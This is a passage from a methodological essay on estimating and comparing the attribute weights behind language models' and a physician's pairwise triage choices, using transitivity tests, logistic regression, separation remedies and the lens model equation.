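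"Reasoning on" also means different things for different models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Models can also still be sensitive to presentation when they reason, and four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed 19% of their verdicts. It is safest to use the reasoning setting that the model will have in practice and to treat any other setting as a different judge.

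### Repeating pairs for the expert

A physician can't answer 7,020 queries, and may remember a pair seen ten minutes earlier. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, offer a practical template. They asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Each time, the researchers shuffled the left-right position of the patients and the order of the attributes to make the pair harder to recognize. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

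How consistent the expert looks depends largely on which pairs are repeated. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a similar kidney study, repeated three pairs on which almost everyone agreed and three that divided people. Participants gave their own usual answer 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. The repeated triage pairs should therefore have the same mix of easy and hard choices as the full set, and the model's consistency should be measured on the same pairs.

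The two figures also have to measure the same thing. A person who gives their usual answer 87% of the time will give the same answer on two random repeats only about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Both kidney studies also shuffled left and right, so their figures combine ordinary inconsistency with any effect of order. The researcher should therefore calculate the model's figure from repeats with shuffled left-right order too.

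Six repeated pairs are too few to judge one physician's consistency. If the true rate of matching is 85%, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points with six pairs and 13 with thirty. Spreading the resulting 160 choices over three sessions keeps each session about as long as those Keswani and colleagues used. It also lets the researcher check for drift. Keswani and colleagues found that policies fitted to different sessions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew.

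### Could any set of weights fit these choices?

Before estimating weights, the researcher can check whether the choices are compatible with any weights at all. The check is transitivity: a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A fixed policy guarantees this, because it gives each option a score J that doesn't depend on the alternative:

- A beats B, so J_A > J_B.
- B beats C, so J_B > J_C.
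- Therefore J_A > J_C, and A beats C.

A judge who applies the policy with some randomness still picks the higher-scoring option more than half the time, so the same argument applies to majority choices. If those choices form a cycle, no single set of weights can describe them, no matter how many attributes the researcher adds.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Each model read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and had to say which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

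Seven descriptions make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues wrote out six such blocks, from the most severe wrongs to the mildest, and showed each in two orders. That gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the choice probabilities from the first token and applied three tests:

- The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The high-certainty test requires the model to follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
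- The mixture test allows the model to switch between several rankings from one choice to the next, as long as each is transitive.

A set can pass the weak test but fail the mixture test. This happens if a model always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. Every ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z, so no mixture of rankings could produce that rate. A weighted sum with logistic noise would pass both tests but might fail the high-certainty one.

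| Model | Weak test (of 12) | High-certainty test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Passing the weak test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance, since coin flips would produce a complete ranking of seven items only 0.24% of the time. The test is strict because a reversed result on one nearly tied pair can make a whole set fail.

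The effect of order is more troubling, because reversing the two descriptions changed the model's ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. Some changes were tiny, such as GPT-5.2 swapping two neighboring principles in its first block. But in Llama 4's fifth block, the preferred answer changed on 20 of the 21 pairs, which means the model was choosing almost entirely by position. Llama 4 still passed the weak test in both orders. A model that always picks the first option can pass if the pairs come from a fixed list, because its ranking is then just the order of the list.

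Position can also cause a failure when the underlying weights are stable. Suppose three options have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and first place adds 1.5. If the lower-scoring option always comes first, option 1 beats option 2 (2.5 to 2), option 2 beats option 3 (3.5 to 3), and option 3 beats option 1 (3 to 2.5). This cycle disappears when the order is reversed. Some of the 24 failures may be of this kind. But position can't explain the cycles that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had among authority, emotional care and loyalty in the second block, because those cycles appeared in both orders.

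Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity after correcting for position and found much more of it. Between 86% and 100% of the triples they scored were transitive, depending on the model. Their portfolios differed on only two numerical attributes, which probably made them easier to rank than stray cats and unfair grades. They also scored each triple separately, which is easier to pass than a test that requires every triple in a set to be transitive. If each triple had an independent 98% chance of being transitive, all 35 triples in one of Wasson and colleagues' sets would be transitive only about half the time.

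Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as researchers often do. After averaging, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Most people in an earlier study by Regenwetter and colleagues had the same two principles at the ends of their rankings. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models share stable and fairly human priorities.

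The individual sets don't support that conclusion. Gemini passed the mixture test on average but didn't pass it in any of its 12 sets. The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok don't match any of those models' individual sets. GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, according to Wasson and colleagues' detailed results, although they say none of its sets matched. The averaged ranking may also partly reflect how severe the violations were, since human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every block.

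Averaging the two orders of the same pair removes a known bias, but averaging different blocks merges choices about different cases. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so we can't tell from their averages how many of the 30 blocks would be transitive after correcting only for order.

Their results also apply only to answers read from the first token with reasoning off, so they don't show whether models would choose more coherently after reasoning.

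For the triage set, the researcher should combine the two orders of each pair and then test transitivity before any further averaging. The model judges every pair, so all 2,925 triples of patients are available. The physician's 130 pairs need to include some complete triples (A against B, B against C and A against C). Sampled choices can form a cycle by chance when patients are nearly tied, so a few cycles are weak evidence of intransitivity. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses Bayes factors to measure how much better or worse the data fit a transitive model than one that allows cycles.

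## Estimating the weights from pairwise choices

If the choices pass the transitivity check, a logistic regression can estimate the weights behind them. The equation follows from the weighted sum. Subtracting the second patient's score from the first's leaves only the difference vector d:

J₁ − J₂ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

A judge with no randomness would pick the first patient whenever this difference is positive. Real judges waver, so the model adds a disturbance σε. Here ε takes a new random value at each choice, from a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and the noise scale σ sets how large the disturbances are. The judge picks the first patient if J₁ − J₂ + σε is above zero. The probability p of that choice then satisfies

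log(p / (1 − p)) = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃) / σ

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the first patient. The regression uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ that make the observed choices most probable. Each coefficient equals a weight divided by σ.

The Bradley-Terry model, which ranks sports teams or chatbots from head-to-head results, is closely related. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) writes it as the same kind of regression, with a 1 for one contestant, a −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else. Applied to the triage set, it would give each of the 27 patients a separate score, which takes 26 free parameters because one score has to be fixed at zero. A policy uses only three weights. If the 26 scores predict new choices much better than the three weights do, the weighted sum is missing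 something, such as an effect of pain that depends on risk.

### Direction and length

The regression can't estimate the weights and the noise separately. If a judge's weights and σ both double, every choice probability stays the same. Allison (1999) derived this for sociologists in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, and Swait and Louviere had raised the same problem in marketing research in 1993. The noise still affects choices. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, show that a judge with unlimited noise picks each option equally often, while a judge with none always picks the higher-scoring one.

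The regression recovers the ratio of each weight to the noise. The direction of the coefficient vector shows how the attributes trade off against one another, which is the policy, and its length shows how decisively the judge follows that policy.

The example in the table has an expert and two models. Each attribute is coded in design steps, where one step is four percentage points of risk, three points of pain, or three days of waiting. The last column gives the choice for a pair with difference vector (1, −1, 0), meaning the first patient is one step higher on risk and one step lower on pain.

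| Judge | Risk | Pain | Wait | Length | Cosine with the expert | Picks the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.74 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Model B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 31% |

For the expert, the log-odds are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, or a probability of 60%. For Model A, they are 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, or 73%. All three of Model A's coefficients are 2.5 times the expert's, so its choices reflect the same trade-offs with less noise. Its larger coefficient for risk therefore doesn't mean that it gives risk more weight relative to the other attributes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 would have exactly the same effect on the one-word answers of a model with the expert's coefficients.

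The cosine compares directions and ignores length:

cosine = (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃) / (length of b × length of c)

where b and c are the two judges' coefficients. It is 1 when the policies are identical and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. Model B's 0.79 sounds close to 1, but on the 162 trade-off pairs in the triage set, Model B and the expert favor different patients in 54 and the same patient in 70. In the other 38, one of them is exactly torn. Cosines run high when all the weights are positive. A judge who weighted the three attributes equally would score 0.93 against this expert. The ordinary correlation between Model B's three coefficients and the expert's is −0.5, because a correlation first subtracts each judge's average. A reader therefore needs to know which of the two statistics a study reports.

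Allison also gives a test of whether two judges differ only in noise. The researcher fits both judges together with one shared set of weights and a single multiplier for the second judge, then fits them separately. If the judges differ only in noise, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits follows a chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom when there are three attributes.

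His own example was the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each extra article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. But every coefficient was smaller for women, and the test did not reject the hypothesis that they all differed by the same multiplier (p = 0.13). Unmeasured factors may just have mattered more in women's careers. Failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't prove that the weights are equal, since the test can miss a real difference in a small sample.

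Neither linear fit nor the length of the coefficient vector can replace a direct measure of consistency from repeated pairs. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains that the noise includes everything that affects the choice but isn't in the equation. A physician who always favors patients with small children will look erratic if the equation leaves out children. Allison estimates that an omitted influence with standard deviation s relative to the random part multiplies all the coefficients by about 1/√(1 + s²). An omitted influence as large as the randomness (s = 1) would cut them to about 71% of their size, even though the judge is no less consistent.

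The problem gets worse when researchers study many judges at once. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* treats much of the variation among consumers as differences in scale, meaning that some choose more randomly than others. Hess and Train reply that such models can't isolate scale, because any tendency of the weights to rise and fall together is counted as a difference in scale. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, found published studies that had misread coefficients in this way. Comparing ratios is safer, such as how many points of pain a judge trades for one percentage point of risk.

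### When a model never varies

Language models often give the same answer every time they face the same choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between kidney patients in 14 scenarios, 60 times each. Depending on the model, between 0.24% and 6.19% of answers went against that model's usual choice. Among human participants, 17.31% of answers went against the majority, but that figure reflects disagreement between people as well as any inconsistency in individuals' own answers. In a second set of comparisons, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' drinking habits or general health.

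If a model's choices are so consistent that some set of coefficients predicts all of them correctly, the regression has no finite best fit. Doubling those coefficients makes every observed choice more probable, and doubling them again does the same, so the best-fitting coefficients are infinite. Statisticians call this complete separation. In quasi-complete separation, the separating coefficients leave some pairs exactly tied, and at least one best-fitting coefficient is still infinite.

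Software may report an infinite estimate as a finite number without warning. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The program printed a strength of −19.24 for the team, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning that both values were actually infinite. Taken literally, the printed values imply no significant difference between Philadelphia and a team that had won 13 of 17.

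In a triage study, separation could make the attribute that a language model never compromises on look statistically insignificant. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) warn in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* that analysts may then drop the variable to "fix" the statistical model. They recommend checking for separation routinely. Their software does this with linear programming, searching for a set of weights that predicts every choice correctly.

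Complete separation also leaves the direction uncertain. For example, a model might always pick the higher-risk patient, use pain only to break ties on risk, and use waiting time only to break ties on both. Coefficients in the ratios 9:3:1 and 900:3:1 would both reproduce all its choices in the triage set, but their cosines with the expert's weights are 0.95 and 0.80.

The most informative remedy is to add closer pairs, on which the model's choices might vary or reverse. One patient could have a 7% risk and a pain rating of 2, and the other a 6% risk and a rating of 8. With weights of 9 : 3 : 1, the model would pick the patient in more pain, and with 900 : 3 : 1, the one at higher risk. If the model picks the higher-risk patient in every realistic pair, it ranks risk above all the other attributes, and an exact weight would add little.

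Graded answers also help, because they preserve the difference between a 98% preference and a 52% one, which a single answer would hide. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the probabilities that models assigned to the answers "A" and "B". They entered each pair twice, once as a choice of A with weight π (the probability of A) and once as a choice of B with weight 1 − π. A physician could rate the strength of each preference instead, but such ratings aren't probabilities, so the length of the resulting vector of attribute weights wouldn't be comparable with the model's.

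The third remedy is a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the sum of their squares from the log-likelihood. Firth's method adds a different term,

½ log |X′WX|

where X is the table of difference vectors and W contains the value p(1 − p) for each choice. The term is largest when every choice is a coin flip, so it pulls the fitted probabilities toward 50%. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the resulting estimates are always finite, provided that no attribute column is an exact combination of the others.

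A finite estimate still isn't a measure of decisiveness, because its size can depend on the number of trials. Suppose patients differ on a single attribute and the model picks the one who is one step higher in all n identical trials. Firth's method gives a coefficient of log(2n + 1), which is 3.0 after 10 trials and 5.3 after 100, although the model's behavior is the same. Atkinson and colleagues used ridge and then rescaled each set of coefficients so that the largest was 100, which discards their overall size. This is sensible for a model whose choices never vary.

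Separation can also occur when a physician answers each pair only once, particularly in a small study. In 10,000 simulations of dose-finding trials, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of samples with 49 observations, 3% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. These rates don't carry over directly to triage, where strong preferences would make separation more likely. If the separation is only quasi-complete, some of the weights may still be estimable. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that the unaffected coefficients can be estimated after dropping the separated observations. For a judge who never trades risk for another attribute but wavers between pain and waiting, pairs with equal risk would still show how the judge weighs those two.

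### The order term and the units

The researcher should also add a constant, b₀, to the equation. The attributes enter as differences, so b₀ is the log-odds of choosing the first-listed patient when the two patients are identical. It therefore measures the effect of the order in which they are listed.

Freedman and Toni include the order term in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). Chandak and colleagues leave it out of the regression for their ValuePrism dilemmas because they randomized the order. Randomizing prevents order from favoring either option overall, but leaving out the term still shrinks the coefficients. In the earlier example, patient A had a true advantage of 0.6 and first place added 1.0. Averaged over both orders, the model picks A 62% of the time, and a fit without the order term would estimate the advantage as 0.48. If first place added 4.0, the estimate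 would be 0.04, so a strong habit of picking the first option would look like indifference between the patients.

Units matter too, because a coefficient is an effect per unit. Changing the units leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosine. If the researcher coded risk as a proportion (0.06 instead of 6%), pain in points and waiting time in days, the cosine between Model B and the expert would rise from 0.79 to 0.999, because the risk coefficients would be large enough to dominate the others. Atkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each difference by the attribute's range. The steps in the triage design also avoid it, as long as both judges get the same coding. However, a coefficient for a step from 2% to 6% doesn't measure the effect of a 30% risk. Comparable units also matter for ridge regression, which penalizes every coefficient on the same scale.

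The units in the case description can also change the choices themselves. *Tipping the scale* reports that writing exercise time in minutes instead of hours makes people perceive larger differences and favor options that do well on that attribute. The physician and the model should therefore read the same numbers in the same units.

### Checking the fitted weights

The model's 7,020 answers are not independent, although standard software will treat them as if they were. If an odd detail makes the model favor one patient, it will do so all 20 times that pair is shown. In the extreme case, where the model gives the same answer every time it sees a pair, there are effectively only 351 observations, and the usual standard errors are too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

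One solution is to cluster the standard errors, as *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) does for comparisons that share a conversational context. Another is to resample. The researcher draws 351 pairs at random with replacement, keeps all answers to each pair together, refits the policy, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the thousand cosines gives an interval for the cosine, which individual standard errors can't provide. Neither method works well near separation. Kosmidis and Firth point out that even with their penalty, the usual intervals miss the true value if the true coefficients are large enough.

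The physician's answers limit the precision of the comparison. With the expert's coefficients and 130 pairs drawn from the trade-offs, the large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.26 for risk, 0.23 for pain and 0.20 for waiting time. The waiting-time coefficient of 0.4 is therefore barely distinguishable from zero. The direction of the coefficient vector is more certain, because the errors tend to push all three coefficients up or down together. It is typically off by about 8 degrees, while the expert and Model B differ by 38 degrees. The vector's length is uncertain by about 23%.

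The fitted policy should also predict choices on pairs that weren't used to fit it. The researcher has to hold out whole pairs, with all their repeats and both orders, or the policy could score well by memorizing. Freedman and Toni had four small models, each with reasoning on and off, choose between drugs, public policies or software described by four attributes at low, medium or high levels. They fitted policies on 400 pairs and tested them on 100 others. The fitted policies predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices, while a rule with equal weights was 11% less accurate.

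Whether 80% is good depends on how predictable the judge is. When Freedman and Toni repeated problems with the order varied, two answers to the same problem matched 73% of the time. At that rate, no rule that ignores order could predict more than about 84% of the choices, so the weighted sum captured most of what such a rule could predict. Freedman and Toni also replaced one drug attribute with the thickness of the label's border. Border thickness was the main influence in the fitted policy for only about 1% of choices, which is a useful check that the method doesn't find influence in every attribute.

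Accuracy tests only the direction of the coefficient vector. The expert's policy and Model A's favor the same patient in every pair, so they have the same accuracy. The researcher can test the vector's length by checking the predicted probabilities. Among pairs where the policy predicts a 73% chance that the judge picks the first patient, the judge should do so about 73% of the time.

Hoffman warned that good prediction doesn't identify the underlying rule. Using data on 569 breast tumors, *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) compared a logistic regression with a rule that classed a tumor as malignant if it met at least two of seven criteria. The two fitted the data almost equally well. Yet for one combination of features, the regression put the probability of cancer at 0.16%, while the other rule put it above one half. No tumor in the data had that combination, so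 the data could not show which was right. The held-out triage pairs should therefore include some unusual combinations, such as low risk with severe pain and a long wait.

### Testing the method on judges with known weights

The last check is a recovery test. The researcher chooses a set of weights, simulates a judge who follows them, and has this judge answer the same pairs as in the real study, with the same number of repeats. The researcher then runs the full analysis on the simulated answers and compares the estimated weights with the chosen ones. For a simulated judge modeled on the expert and answering 130 trade-off pairs, the cosine between the two sets of weights should typically be about 0.99. A much lower value would suggest a coding error or a poor set of pairs.

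Models A and B are also worth simulating, to confirm that the analysis can distinguish noise from different priorities at this sample size. The simulations should also include judges that break the assumptions, such as one that mostly picks the first patient or one that uses an attribute missing from the equation. If the results for one of these judges look like an ordinary policy with a lot of noise, the results for a real model with the same habit would too.

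Simulated judges follow the equation by construction, which makes the test easy. Atkinson and colleagues ran a harder version with real language models. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about the noise and price of washing machines. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose as each character would, without stating the weights. After 1,000 training steps, a logistic regression on only 16 graded choices per character recovered weights that correlated 0.82 on average with the true ones. After 3,000 steps, the average correlation was 0.92.

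The shortfall from 1 may have arisen because the model learned the weights imperfectly, because the regression recovered them imperfectly, or both. The rise with further training suggests that imperfect learning explains a good part of it. The test still favors the method, because the training rewarded choices that followed a weighted sum, and a model without that training may not follow one when choosing between patients.

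## Splitting agreement into matching weights and consistency

Once the researcher has fitted a policy to each judge, the lens model equation can show how much of their agreement comes from similar weights and how much from everything the weights miss:

r_a = G R_m R_x + C √(1 − R_m²) √(1 − R_x²)

Agreement, r_a, is the correlation between the model's and the expert's judgments of the same pairs. The matching index, G, is the correlation between the judgments that the two fitted policies predict. R_m and R_x are the linear fit of the model and the expert, meaning how closely each judge's answers follow that judge's own policy. C is the residual correlation, the correlation between what the two policies leave unexplained. (It is unrelated to the C in Kohane's index.)

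The equation got its present form from a peer review. The editor of *Psychological Review* sent a manuscript by Hammond and two colleagues to the statistician Ledyard Tucker, who found nothing wrong with it but sent back a simpler equation. Hammond was so impressed that he urged the editor to publish the review. Tucker rewrote it to introduce the term G, and it appeared in 1964. Thomas Stewart, a student of Tucker's, tells the story in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* (2004). Tucker's version replaces the expert with a measured outcome, such as a patient's IQ.

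### Why only two terms remain

The derivation is easiest to follow if the model and the physician each rate how strongly they favor one patient over the other, from −10 to 10. The order of the two patients is arbitrary, so the researcher enters each pair in both orders and reverses the signs the second time. This makes every average zero.

Each rating is the sum of what the judge's fitted policy predicts, Ŷ, and a residual, e:

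Y_m = Ŷ_m + e_m

Y_x = Ŷ_x + e_x

The covariance of the two sets of ratings, which measures how far they rise and fall together, then has four terms:

cov(Y_m, Y_x) = cov(Ŷ_m, Ŷ_x) + cov(e_m, e_x) + cov(Ŷ_m, e_x) + cov(e_m, Ŷ_x)

The last two are cross terms, which pair one judge's predictions with the other's residuals. They vanish because of how least squares, the standard method of linear regression, chooses the weights. It minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. If the model's residuals tended to be positive when the first patient had waited longer, a larger weight on waiting time would shrink them, so the current weights couldn't be the best ones. At the minimum, no small change in any weight helps, which means that the slope of the sum of squares is zero for every attribute j:

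−2 Σ d_j e_m = 0

The model's residuals therefore have zero covariance with the differences in risk, pain and waiting time. The expert's predictions are a weighted sum of those same differences, v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃, so

cov(e_m, Ŷ_x) = v₁ cov(e_m, d₁) + v₂ cov(e_m, d₂) + v₃ cov(e_m, d₃) = 0

Swapping the judges removes the other cross term in the same way.

The split works only if both equations use the same attributes and the same pairs. If the physician's equation included the patient's age and the model's didn't, the model's residuals could still vary with age, and a cross term would remain. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to judges who use different attributes.

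The last step is to divide by the standard deviations of Y_m and Y_x, which turns the covariance into a correlation. Each judge's residuals also have zero covariance with that judge's own predictions, so the predictions account for a share R² of the variance in the ratings and the residuals for the other 1 − R². The standard deviations of the predictions and residuals are therefore R and √(1 − R²) times that of the ratings, which gives the two terms of the lens model equation. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of ratings, even those of a judge who uses nothing like a weighted sum.

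G resembles the cosine between two sets of coefficients, but it also depends on the pairs. G equals the cosine if the columns of difference vectors are uncorrelated and equally spread, as they are over all 351 triage pairs. Over those pairs, both are 0.79 for the expert and Model B from the earlier example. Over the 162 trade-off pairs, where the columns are negatively correlated, G is only 0.34, although neither judge's weights have changed. Values of G are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of pairs.

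### Two models with the same agreement

Suppose the expert's linear fit is 0.80 and C is zero, so r_a = G R_m R_x. Model D applies its own weights with almost perfect consistency, but they differ from the expert's. Model E has nearly the expert's weights but applies them inconsistently.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Matching index (G) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Linear fit (R_m) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with the expert (r_a) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
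| Agreement after averaging ten answers per pair | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Agreement after replacing the model with its own equation | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Averaging ten answers helps Model E but barely changes Model D, which has almost no noise to remove. If Model E's departures from its policy are random, the mean of ten answers has a tenth of the noise variance of a single answer. The share of variance that its policy explains then rises from 36% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.064) = 85%, so R_m rises to 0.92.

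The last row shows the limiting case, an equation, which follows its own policy perfectly, so R_m becomes 1 and agreement becomes G × R_x. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, calculated the corresponding figure for people predicting real outcomes. Across 259 tasks, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and equations fitted to those judgments would have reached 0.64.

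Model D can agree more closely with the expert only if its weights change. With the expert's exact weights, its agreement would reach 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.78. While C is zero, no model can exceed 0.80, because nothing the model does predicts the expert's departures from their own policy.

If C isn't zero, replacing a model with its equation has a cost, since the equation also discards any good judgment that the weights fail to describe. The replacement agrees better with the expert only when

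G R_x (1 − R_m) > C √(1 − R_m²) √(1 − R_x²)

The replacement is worse than Model E only if C is above about 0.65, but a C just above 0.08 makes it worse than Model D. Karelaia and Hogarth explain that C can differ from zero if the analysis omits an attribute or if the judges respond to one nonlinearly. They assumed C was zero for experimental papers that didn't report it, which was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. A researcher comparing a language model with a physician doesn't have that basis for assuming zero and should calculate C.

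### Separating noise from a wrong equation

So far we have treated Model E's poor fit as inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise call R "response consistency". But the fit can be just as poor for a judge who consistently applies a complicated rule, and we can only distinguish the two cases by repeating pairs.

If the random part of each answer is new every time, only the stable part can make two sets of answers to the same pairs correlate. Retest reliability then equals the stable share of the variance. Since R² is the share that the weighted sum explains, subtraction gives the rest:

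noise = 1 − retest reliability

stable but unmodelled = retest reliability − R²

Here are two judges who both have a linear fit of 0.80.

| | Retest reliability 0.73 | Retest reliability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the weighted sum | 64% | 64% |
| Stable but unmodelled | 9% | 35% |
| Noise | 27% | 1% |
| Best linear fit that averaging could reach | 0.94 | 0.80 |

With a reliability of 0.73, most of the unexplained variance is noise, and averaging enough answers would raise the linear fit to √(0.64 / 0.73) = 0.94. If the reliability is 0.99 instead, there is almost no noise to average out, so the judge is following some rule that the equation doesn't contain. Perhaps risk has no effect on the answers until it reaches 10%, or pain affects them only when the risk is low.

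A language model that gives almost the same answers when asked again is in this position, so a low R suggests that the equation is wrong. The researcher should then add the missing terms and check whether they improve predictions on held-out pairs. If Model E had a reliability of 0.99, averaging its answers would leave its agreement with the expert at 0.47. Replacing the model with its equation would still raise agreement to 0.78, but only by removing a rule that the model applies consistently. That rule might be sensible, like the exception for a newborn with heart valve disease.

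How the researcher repeats the pairs determines what counts as noise. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.99 between identical prompts but at 0.80 between rewordings of the same case, and that R² is again 0.64. Then 1% of the variance is noise between repeats, 19% depends on the wording, and 16% is stable across wordings but missing from the equation. A researcher who had only identical repeats would mistake the 19% that depends on the wording for a rule about patients that the equation lacks.

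Memory and drift can distort the split for a human judge. A physician who remembers earlier answers will look too reliable, which makes noise look like a missing rule, while one whose views change between sessions will look too noisy. Judges are also less consistent on cases that divide people, as in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern among diagnosticians who rated mammograms or lower-spine images twice.

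Because the physician repeated only 30 pairs, the observed reliability of 0.73 also has a wide 95% interval, about 0.50 to 0.86, so noise could make up anywhere from 14% to 50% of the variance. The 9% that seemed stable but that the equation did not explain could easily be zero. Showing that a language model's equation is wrong is much easier, because researchers can give it every pair many times.

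Reliability also limits how large C can be. One judge's random noise doesn't correlate with another's, so C can only come from the stable, unmodelled parts of their judgments. If both judges have a linear fit of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.73, C can't exceed 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25, and it can add at most 0.09 to their agreement. With a reliability of 0.99 instead, it can add up to 0.35. C can be near zero between two highly repeatable judges even when the equation is incomplete, since each may be following a different rule that the equation omits.

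### Disagreement between two people

In 1965 Hammond proposed that people who disagree about a problem may be using its attributes differently or inconsistently, so researchers could study the conflict without examining anyone's motives or values. The following year, Hammond, Wilkins and Todd published work that used one person's judgments as the criterion for another's. Karelaia and Hogarth left such studies out of their review because the equation then describes agreement between people rather than accuracy.

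In the standard experiment, the researchers first trained two people separately to rely on different attributes, then brought them together without telling them about the difference. For each new case, both people judged alone and announced their answers. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then each privately wrote a revised judgment. Because the researchers had created the difference in weights, they could track what happened to it.

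Brehmer ran many of these experiments and reviewed the field in 1976. The lens model equation shows how the false disagreement he found can persist after two people's policies have converged. Suppose two people begin with a G of 0.50 and a linear fit of 0.95 each. With C at zero, their agreement is 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.45. After many cases, G has risen to 0.90, but each person's linear fit has dropped to 0.70, so their agreement is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.44. Their weights now almost match, but they see about as much conflict as before, and each may well conclude that the other hasn't changed.

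Brehmer attributed the loss of consistency to people giving up their old policies faster than they took up new ones, which left them without a firm policy for a while. Pairs also agreed less when the attributes predicted the right answer poorly, mainly because each person became less consistent. They agreed more when the attributes were correlated, even though their weights had converged less.

Hammond and Brehmer also built a computer program, POLICY, that let two people see each other's weights, change their own, and see how the change affected their disagreement. This kind of feedback helped people settle conflicts faster, presumably because it takes a long time to work out someone's weights from their answers when both people are inconsistent.

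The same pattern could appear when someone tries to align a language model with an expert. Example decisions in a prompt might move the model's attribute weights toward the expert's but also make its answers less consistent, leaving agreement unchanged or lower. Kohane's example decisions lowered both Claude's kappa with him and the kappa between Claude's own runs. This could be an instance of that pattern, but it could equally have happened without any change in Claude's weights. To find out, a researcher would have to estimate G, R_m and retest reliability before and after adding the examples.

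However, Brehmer's explanation may not apply to a model that answers each pair in a new conversation, because such a model has no old habit to unlearn from one case to the next. G also means something different here, because Hammond's participants had learned their weights in the laboratory an hour earlier and had no stake in them. When a model and a physician disagree over whether pain should matter more than risk, the difference in their weights may be the difference in values that Hammond wanted to set aside.

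### Yes-or-no choices

The researcher can code each choice in the triage study as 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second. If both judges pick the first patient half the time, the correlation between their coded choices equals Cohen's kappa, so the lens model equation can also split a kappa into its parts. The equation remains exact if the researcher fits the choices by least squares, but the resulting linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

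Logistic regression avoids impossible probabilities, but the two-term equation then holds only approximately. Maximum likelihood still makes the residuals uncorrelated with every attribute in the equation. The predicted probability, however, is an S-shaped function of the weighted sum. Residuals that are uncorrelated with risk and pain can still be correlated with a curved function of them, so the cross terms return:

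r_a = G s_m s_x + C₁ u_m u_x + C₂ s_x u_m + C₃ u_x s_m

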